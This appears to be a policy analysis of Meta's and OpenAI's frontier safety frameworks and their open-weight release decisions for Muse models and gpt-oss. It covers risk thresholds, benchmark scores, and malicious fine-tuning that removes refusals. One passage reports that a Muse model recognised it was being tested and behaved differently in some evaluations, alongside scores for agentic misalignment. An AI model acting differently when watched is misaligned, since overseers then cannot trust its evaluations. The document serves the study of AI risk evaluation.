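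For open weights, the value of these tests depends mainly on whether the attacks include retraining. A model might refuse 475 of the 500 questions as released and 300 when an attacker uses clever prompts, passing both tests easily, but refuse only 10 after someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy. The two passing scores would still be useful evidence of how the model responds to ordinary users and to people who only know how to write prompts.

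The 40% requirement would be very hard to meet if Meta counted retraining as an attack, because further training has so far reversed such protections easily. Meta's general rule about adversaries who can retrain open models points towards this stricter reading, but the passage on biological refusals does not repeat the rule, and the word "typical" leaves Meta considerable discretion. A model rated high for biological risk would almost certainly stay closed under the strict reading, whereas the loose reading would let Meta release it with refusal training that an attacker can remove.

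The rating before mitigations is therefore the more informative result for an open model. Meta can remove the refusals, train the model further on biology, and see how much help it gives. If it gives very little, an attacker would also gain little by removing the refusals, but if it gives a lot, high refusal scores should not reassure anyone about the weights.

Version 2 also sets numerical limits for loss of control. They apply once a model can, for example, usually complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta then wants a score of at least 40% on the honesty test MASK, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. A user could change both scores by retraining the model. Meta also plans to detect dangerous behaviour during deployment, which it cannot do when the model runs on other people's machines.

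### Who decides

In 2025 Meta wrote only that "a leadership team" would approve releases and that senior decision-makers would make the final decision on whether uplift was significant. Version 2 names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who set the rating before mitigations. Afterwards, either of them may ask for more tests, require more mitigations or approve the deployment, although another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the Director is not an independent check.

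The same two people also confirm changes to the framework. Employees who believe that Meta has broken it can report anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate. The reports go to these two people and the company's internal governance team, so if an employee reported that the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous release, that officer would receive the report.

Meta promises to publish a report with each new frontier release that explains the tests, the mitigations and the grounds for the decision, with some details left out to protect trade secrets. The first of these, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, describes the governance process that led to the launch. Outsiders can use such reports to find errors, but usually only after the model is out, when a decision to release open weights can no longer be reversed.

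The board may now have a larger role. In August 2026 Meta said it would give its independent board of directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. This would be a change from version 2, under which the board oversees compliance in general, but authority over the criteria is not a vote on each release. Meta made the promise while Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was arguing for more openness. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* argues that superintelligence should be widely distributed rather than centralised. Meta did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open in October.

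### Objections to the first version

The most serious objection to version 1.1 concerned the words "uniquely enable". There is nearly always another way to do a harmful thing, even if it is slow and expensive, so a company could deny that its model was ever essential. Version 2 largely fixes this by requiring mitigations before release for a model that is only a material factor, though "uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical level.

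Meta only partly fixed another weakness, the moving baseline, because the control group in an uplift study can still use existing AI models.

Like the Seoul pledge, Version 1.1 covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. Version 2 also covers any model that is likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's earlier models, or at least as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without mitigations. It also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. This is a considerable improvement because Meta's open models may trail its rivals' closed ones.

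Version 1.1 also lacked numerical thresholds. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive measures of uplift, so outsiders could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Version 2 has some numbers but does not require an independent audit. Its only firm number for dangerous capability is 75% on simple hacking challenges, and reaching it only leads to more tests. Meta calls the biological refusal scores an "illustrative example" and says the loss-of-control figures are "subject to revision".

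In version 1.1, Meta said it would weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical level, so a useful model might have been released despite a high rating. As written, version 2 has no such exception at the high level, and a model rated high must reach "moderate or lower" however useful it is. Meta still argues in a separate section that its decisions should consider benefits.

Neither version prevents Meta from changing the rules after a model reaches a risk threshold. In the 2025 version, the procedure at the critical level included adding scenarios and rating the model again. Version 2 drops that procedure, but Meta may still remove outcomes or scenarios, change how it prepares models for testing, and re-evaluate a model under the revised framework. Meta has promised to publish a justification for each change in the change log, but the log for version 2 gives few reasons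 and does not mention the new "net new" test. Meta could therefore loosen a threshold shortly before a release, and the framework does not require it to wait or to consult anyone outside the company.

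## What did Meta do with its Muse models?

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg signalled that Meta would not publish every model it built. In a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised to share the benefits of advanced AI widely, but he expected the technology to raise new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Until then Meta had published the weights of its main language models, the Llama family. Over the next fifteen months it kept most of their successors, the Muse models, on its own servers and published the weights of two.

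### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first Muse model, on April 8, 2026. The model powers the Meta AI assistant, and Meta kept its weights private. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would also include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. According to BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary of an interview with him, the model had triggered safety checks in biochemistry, cyber capabilities and loss of control. Wang added that open release would depend on passing rigorous security evaluations. The summary paraphrases Wang, so it is weak evidence of exactly what he said.

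The three domains are also hard to reconcile with Meta's own findings. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high before mitigations only for chemical and biological risks. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control "moderate or lower".

The summary may simply list every domain that Meta tests. Or Wang may have meant a different release from the one in the report. Meta's April ratings apply to Muse Spark inside Meta AI, where users could not retrain the model or connect it to their own tools. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta likewise judged the model to be within "safe margins" only "given its deployment context". If Meta had also rated an open release, it might well have given it a worse cybersecurity rating.

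If that second reading is right, Wang's remark would be the closest thing to a public case of Meta withholding weights under its framework. Confirming that reading would require Meta's rating for the open release it decided against, but the ratings in the April report are for the closed release.

### The ratings in April and July

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, first to a small group of outside users and then to developers through an API. It published ratings for both models.

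| Risk domain | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High before mitigations, moderate or lower after | High before mitigations, moderate or lower after |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower before and after | High not ruled out before mitigations, moderate or lower after |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower before and after | Moderate or lower before and after |

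In June Meta also gave the April ratings to Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents.

These are some of the scores behind the ratings, all out of 100. A higher score means a more capable or safer model, except in the last row.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Solving problems in virology experiments | 49.7 | 52.0 |
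| ABC Bench, screening evasion | Getting around biosecurity screening | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| BioTIER | Refusing dangerous biology questions | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges, one attempt each | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws in real software | 43.5 | 59.0 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete attacks with many steps | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 95.7 |
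| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful behaviour by an AI agent | 47.7 | 1.1 |

For biology and chemistry, Meta also tested what it calls bottlenecks, the steps most likely to stop someone trying to make a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. The strongest of three unnamed open models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0 on the same tests. People could therefore already download a model about as helpful, but Meta still rated Muse Spark high. This fits the "net new" test in version 2 of its framework. A company reasoning from marginal risk could have used the same scores to argue for releasing the weights.

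The cyber results changed much more between April and July. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench challenges on single attempts, and extra attempts can only raise that score. If Meta used these challenges for its 75% rule, the model was far above the threshold. The April model solved 65.4% on single attempts, so with extra attempts it may well have passed the threshold too.

However, the April model's results on harder tests support the moderate rating. The security company Irregular examined the model separately and reported in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges at least once but could not combine such steps into a full attack.

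Results on the harder tests in July were mixed. Muse Spark 1.1 completed almost none of the multi-step attacks, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26.0, and scored only 0.8 on ExploitGym, another difficult hacking test. But it could reproduce more than half of the known software flaws in CyberGym. Meta might have argued for a moderate rating on this evidence, but it took the more cautious course and treated the model as high. In some passages of its July report, Meta wrote that it could not rule out a high rating, while in another it wrote that the model had "demonstrated" capabilities at that level.

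For loss of control, the April model scored 47.7 on the test of misaligned behaviour by agents, close to version 2's limit of 50. Three months later Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1, a large improvement, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the April model showed more awareness of being tested than any it had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

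### How Meta got from high to moderate

Meta reduced the April model's biological and chemical risk with refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. In July it adapted these mitigations to the API and used a similar combination for cyber risks. It has not published the full list of mitigations, because that would help people get around them.

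Only the refusals would have carried over if Meta had released the weights. Meta attributed the April model's strong refusals partly to filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The effects of filtering also carry over, but Meta presumably tested a model trained on the filtered data, so the high rating already reflected them.

Muse Spark 1.1 refused or safely answered 97.7% of the BioTIER questions, well above the 80% that Meta's framework gives as an example. The April figure of 98.0% came from the whole deployed system, including its guardrails. The July figure of 97.7% appears to come from the model alone, judging by the names Meta uses for its test versions. If so, a downloaded copy of 1.1 would have refused nearly as often as the hosted one until someone retrained it.

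Meta's July tests also included a "helpful-only" variant, which had not gone through refusal training. This shows roughly what an attacker would get by only removing the refusals. The malicious fine-tuning that version 2 requires for an open release goes further, because it also makes the model better at biology or hacking. The July ratings cover only a model on Meta's servers, and ratings for published weights would probably be no lower.

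### Muse Glimmer

In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. According to a copy of the model card that arpecious republished in *Optime 30B*, Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, meaning that it used the larger model to train the smaller one. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and modify Glimmer almost without restriction. It runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, about what a good gaming computer has, according to Unsloth's instructions for home users, *Muse Glimmer*.

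Glimmer was the first open model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that Wang leads, so by August Meta had kept Zuckerberg's promise that the family would include open models. The release is weaker evidence about the withholding clause, because a small model usually knows much less than the large model it was distilled from, and one this size may be too weak to count as Frontier AI under Meta's framework. Still, Meta had rated Muse Spark high for biology, and distillation is meant to pass on ability. It would be useful to test how much dangerous knowledge Glimmer kept.

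### What Meta released in October

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

Which model this is isn't clear from its name, but Meta's PyTorch team, which develops software for training and running models, identified it as a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta had first released 1.2 in August. Before publishing the weights, it trained the model further to make it harder to misuse when running without Meta's external filters.

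Meta announced that the model had "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that the results showed strong safeguards. In the announcement, it did not give a rating for any risk domain, before or after mitigations, or say whether it had tested the model after malicious fine-tuning. It referred readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

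Meta did not explain in the announcement how it judged the risk acceptable when it had rated a closely related model high three months earlier. Muse Spark 1.2 came out a month after 1.1 and specialises in coding, so it is unlikely to have been much less capable at hacking, and there is no obvious reason why it would be less capable in biology. Most probably its risk was also high before mitigations in at least one domain, and Meta could no longer rely on monitoring users to reduce it.

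Meta may have found a way to make the refusals persist after retraining, though it would probably advertise such an important result. It may instead have used training to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, but further training can often restore such knowledge.

Less reassuringly, Meta may have tested the refusals only against people who write clever prompts. This fits the PyTorch team's wording best, since a "standalone model without system guardrails" has no external filters but still has its own refusals. In the same post, the team announced software for retraining the model, available from the first day. Retraining a model this large takes much more hardware than running it, so most people won't try, but a well-funded group could rent the hardware.

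Finally, Meta may have applied different thresholds after renaming its framework. If the new rules compare a model with the open models already available, the October release would have been easier to justify than one in April.

If Meta followed version 2, it must have retrained a copy of the model and tested it before the release, so the results should exist. The most useful figures in a model card or evaluation report would be the ratings before mitigations and the retrained copy's scores on biology and hacking.

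Meta's full safety report on the first Muse Spark is dated April 28, twenty days after the model's launch. If an outside expert had found a serious mistake in the report, Meta could still have restricted the model, which it cannot do with Muse Spark Open.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Six weeks later, it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 instead.

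PyTorch notes that Muse Spark Open and 1.3 share the same base model, meaning the model before it is trained to be an assistant. A language model learns most of what it knows before that later training. Keeping 1.3 closed therefore probably does little to restrict access to biological knowledge, since much the same knowledge should be in Muse Spark Open's weights, which people can already download. It may do more to limit hacking, where skill at long tasks depends heavily on the later training.

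On October 12, three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta announced API access to Muse Wonder in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, as of October 12, the company had not said whether it would publish the weights.

By October 21, Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Citing Bloomberg, Kitson added that Wang had described a general practice of not open-sourcing Meta's most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This is quite different from the explanation attributed to him for Muse Spark, because a model that fails a safety check should stay closed however old it is, whereas the general practice keeps a model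 closed while it is Meta's best.

### Safety or business?

Meta had a safety reason to keep the first Muse Spark closed. It had rated the model high for biological and chemical risks, and some of the mitigations that reduced the rating work only when Meta hosts the model. Under its framework, Meta could not publish the weights unless it had mitigations that still worked when others ran the model, and in April it may not have had them. The extra safety training in October suggests that Meta saw a difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

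Meta also had strong commercial reasons to withhold the weights. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a data company that Wang had co-founded, and then hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The article links Muse Spark's strengths to Meta's product ambitions. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. A company might not want to give its rivals such an efficient model, even though the weights alone would not reveal the whole method. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or more before he had seen the models. From July, Meta also had an API business to protect.

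Zuckerberg's letter is evidence for both explanations. He gave safety as the reason for being selective about what to publish, but he wrote the letter more than eight months before Muse Spark came out, so the decision to publish less did not begin with that model's test results. More recently, Kitson notes, he suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, while Meta was doing the same with Muse Wonder.

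The October release is the best evidence for whether Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety or commercial reasons. If the reason was safety, something about the risk should have changed by October, such as a lower rating before mitigations or a safeguard that survives retraining. Meta's announcement described extra training but did not show that it had this effect. If the reason was commercial, one would expect Meta to open a model once it had something better to sell, and it did so when 1.3 was already on the market and Muse Wonder was three days old.

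The commercial explanation therefore fits the whole sequence better, although safety concerns alone could have stopped an open release in April. The safety explanation would be much stronger if tests found that a retrained copy of Muse Spark Open gave attackers little help, because that would mean Meta had waited until it could publish this kind of model without helping them much.

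## What tests did OpenAI set for releasing gpt-oss?

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, after asking three questions about the larger model. Did it reach the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework as released? Could an attacker bring it to High in biology or cybersecurity by training it further? Would its release make open models significantly more capable in biology? OpenAI answered no to all three. Its framework called for the first two tests. OpenAI added the third for this release and did not say whether a yes would have stopped the release.

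### The thresholds in version 2

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, was in force at the time. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds in each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
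| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

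OpenAI rates a model's risk before safeguards by testing a version that almost never refuses. If a model is rated High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In biology and cybersecurity, a High rating requires safeguards against misuse before external release and strong security during development. In self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is strong security during development.

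If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. It had not specified any in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The biology threshold compares models with the tools of 2021, so a rival's newer open model cannot lower an OpenAI model's rating. This makes the threshold stricter than a test of marginal risk. But the phrase "sufficiently minimized" is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

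### A High rating and published weights

Version 2 has no separate rule that a High model must stay closed. However, OpenAI counts releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. It also wants its testers to match their methods to the access an attacker will have, which includes "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

In practice, a High rating in biology would make an open release very hard to justify. OpenAI can argue in three ways that it has dealt with a route to misuse: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, OpenAI would catch them in time if they did, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI cannot monitor or vet the users of published weights, so it would have to show that even someone who retrains the model could not get dangerous help from it. Refusal training would not be enough, because OpenAI's researchers removed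 nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals without making the model less capable. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might work better, and OpenAI lists it as a possible safeguard.

The security requirement at High is also hard to reconcile with releasing the weights. A company that must protect a model's weights from theft would defeat that protection by posting them on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not discuss this in the framework, so the conclusion that a High model stays closed is an inference.

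### The clause on rivals

OpenAI can relax the safeguards it requires in a risk category if another developer releases a model that reaches High or Critical in that category without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

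Suppose a rival publishes a model that helps novices make a known pathogen, with only basic refusal training to prevent it, and OpenAI has kept a similar model closed. Under the clause, OpenAI could decide that stronger refusal training was now sufficient, announce the change and publish its own weights. Its safeguards would be more protective than the rival's, even if an attacker could remove both within days. The condition about overall risk might still block the release, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and meeting it becomes easier once a similar model is available to download.

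Other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's decision without this clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require public acknowledgement or the clause's other conditions for that step.

OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss because it rated the model below High. Like the clause, the comparison with other open models concerns what rivals have released, but it was an additional test and did not relax the High threshold.

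### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do, but it cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and can act without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

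The group reviewed the fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss and concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's model card gives only this conclusion, though any disagreement within the group would also be useful evidence.

### Standing rules and a one-off question

Version 2 already required OpenAI to test the default model, meaning the model as released. OpenAI runs automated tests on every new frontier model and sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model had reached a threshold. The larger gpt-oss model scored below those levels in all three categories. In self-improvement, it did no better than OpenAI's existing models, though it came within two percentage points of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers.

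The fine-tuning test also had a basis in OpenAI's framework, which gave it as an example of good testing but set no minimum effort. Meta's 2026 framework has a similar rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that OpenAI had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models and then quietly dropped the promise. Adler, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, still praised the company for testing gpt-oss this way.

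Version 2 did not require OpenAI to compare gpt-oss with other open models. OpenAI wrote that it "chose to investigate" this because it planned to publish the weights and the model was strong in biology. The researchers who ran the tests said they gave more weight to marginal risk than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little after publication. Mowshowitz thought that combining an absolute limit with a relative one was the right rule for an open release, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". OpenAI has not promised that different answers would stop a release.

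Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI delayed the release but does not give a reason. The model card does not link the delay to a test result, so it does not show that the withholding clause ever took effect.

The timing of the tests affected the comparison, and gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if they had ended earlier. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the leading Chinese open model when testing began. In SecureBio's tests, a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier.

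### The malicious fine-tuning study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and three colleagues, all at OpenAI, describe how the company tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. They argue that earlier developers of open models had mostly measured only whether the released model refused harmful requests.

OpenAI had in mind an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. This fits a well-funded criminal group better than a lone amateur. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could have matched in 2025.

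The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, another to also be good at biology, and a third to be good at hacking. The biology version could search the web, and the hacking version could use a computer terminal. The researchers left out self-improvement because they considered the model far from the High risk threshold in that area and unlikely to get much closer through this kind of training.

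OpenAI compared these maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with the three Chinese open models and with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the Chinese models, so the study probably understates what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the finding wherever another open model still performed about as well.

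### Results in biology

The model card and the study compare the models with human experts on several biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about making biological threats | About 20% | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models exceeded 63%, none exceeded 80% |
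| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | All models scored higher |
| ProtocolQA: finding serious errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | All models scored below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | All models scored lower |

A "strong expert" here is one who scored higher than about 80% of the experts tested. The expert groups were small, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench.

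The models had extensive knowledge but were worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI weighed this weakness heavily. It also noted that gpt-oss handles only text, so a user could not give it a picture of a failed experiment.

In biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran inside OpenAI, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other tests. In the model card, however, o3 scored higher on hands-on knowledge too. The scores are not exactly comparable because the study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one. On four further tests from SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

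The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models compared in biology, but its lead was often within the margin of error. It matched Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge and was only slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss were clearly ahead of all the others. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's "no" to the comparison question therefore meant that the increase was small, but the company had not defined beforehand how large an increase would count as significant.

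Mowshowitz thought one of the charts showed a potentially substantial jump. He also said that gpt-oss was much cheaper and faster to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but he was unsure whether this would matter to an attacker. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured marginal risk only by test scores, leaving out how easy a model is to run or retrain.

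### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model improved by less than the margin of error and scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish. None of the models completed an attack without help.

Much of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web search. But the original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, and web search gave the fine-tuned model useful information only 4% of the time. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and extra hacking practice did little to fix these problems.

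An attacker can also try again when the model fails. Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extending the trend in their results, that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That could be practical for somebody using their own computers to search public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

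These results are convincing evidence that the model was below the High threshold for cybersecurity in August 2025. It completed none of the full attacks, and even o3 was well below High. The biology result is less certain because the models were already above expert level on several tests.

### How much depends on o3

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High in biology relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. If the rating of o3 was wrong, the case depends on the comparison with experts alone.

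o3 came close to a High rating in biology. According to METR, which reviewed the fine-tuning method for OpenAI, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's score on that test could therefore have decided whether OpenAI rated it High. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

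OpenAI received an outside recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it measured an ability that the other tests missed. That argument is reasonable, but keeping the test also favoured release, since models scored below experts on it. The new TroubleshootingBench gives OpenAI's position some independent support, because o3 and gpt-oss also scored below strong experts on it, and its procedures were not available online for models to learn.

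### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. They received an early draft of the study and details of the training data, and could question the researchers in a one-hour meeting. METR also read transcripts from a fine-tuned model, but that model was o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' advice, so METR knew the final results mainly from the published study.

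OpenAI required recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, improve the fine-tuning or the tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent. For example, it asked OpenAI to check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed. In total, reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. Among other changes, it added training material on laboratory errors and a new test whose answers the model could not have seen. It declined to run every test with one method of getting better answers, because partial trials had suggested that the method would help little.

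METR's remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not show METR the thresholds or how it had chosen and registered them. The thresholds may have been sensible, but outsiders can't check the scores they can see against them or confirm that OpenAI left them unchanged after seeing the results.

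METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the retrained version for others to build on. Such a company could pass on dangerous abilities without intending harm.

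METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. It removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions did not change.

### Was gpt-oss really below High?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, doubted that OpenAI's test results ruled out a High rating in biology for any model as capable as gpt-oss. In a post titled *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, he estimated a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, fit OpenAI's description of High in biology, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He was reasonably happy with the tests themselves and accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models.

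He nevertheless tentatively supported the release. He expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long term, and thought that safety researchers, including his own group, would find the model useful. But he estimated that it would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills two million people, for example, would give the same figure. Because of those expected deaths, he was reluctant to endorse the decision strongly.

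People replying to his post questioned what the tests measure. One argued that gpt-oss did much worse on unusual or private tests than on well-known ones, and so posed almost no risk. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that making a weapon takes manual skills that written questions cannot test, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. The tests could therefore overstate the danger, because a novice helped by a high-scoring model would still lack those skills. The criticism also means that the narrow failures on ProtocolQA are weak evidence of safety.

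Before fine-tuning began, OpenAI had tried to reduce the risk by filtering hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data. The filter seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen more of this material. Greenblatt also suspected that it did little, but gave a 40% chance that its effect was large. If it was, an attacker might gain by training gpt-oss on the removed documents, and OpenAI's experiments did not test this. Wallace and colleagues listed this gap among the study's limitations, along with their small training sets and fairly simple tools.

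Version 2 does not state how confident OpenAI must be before it rates a model below High, so Greenblatt's 25% estimate could support either decision. If a model counts as High unless tests rule that out, anyone who shared his estimate would have withheld the weights. He would have agreed with OpenAI if a model gets whichever rating is most likely.

Mowshowitz opposed the release, mainly because he expected rivals, especially in China, to train their own models on gpt-oss's outputs and catch up faster. None of the three questions covered this risk. He also worried that companies could pass the comparison test repeatedly, each releasing a model slightly better than the last open one. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any single large step. The High threshold should catch this eventually, unless OpenAI relaxes it under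 the clause on rivals.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft uses the same title), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. It has its own rule against deploying a model while the model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

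OpenAI promises in this document to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses mitigations, and that promise should cover published weights. The document has no specific rule for open models and no equivalent of the clause on rivals. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. Applied strictly, this more cautious practice would make a borderline case like gpt-oss harder to release openly.

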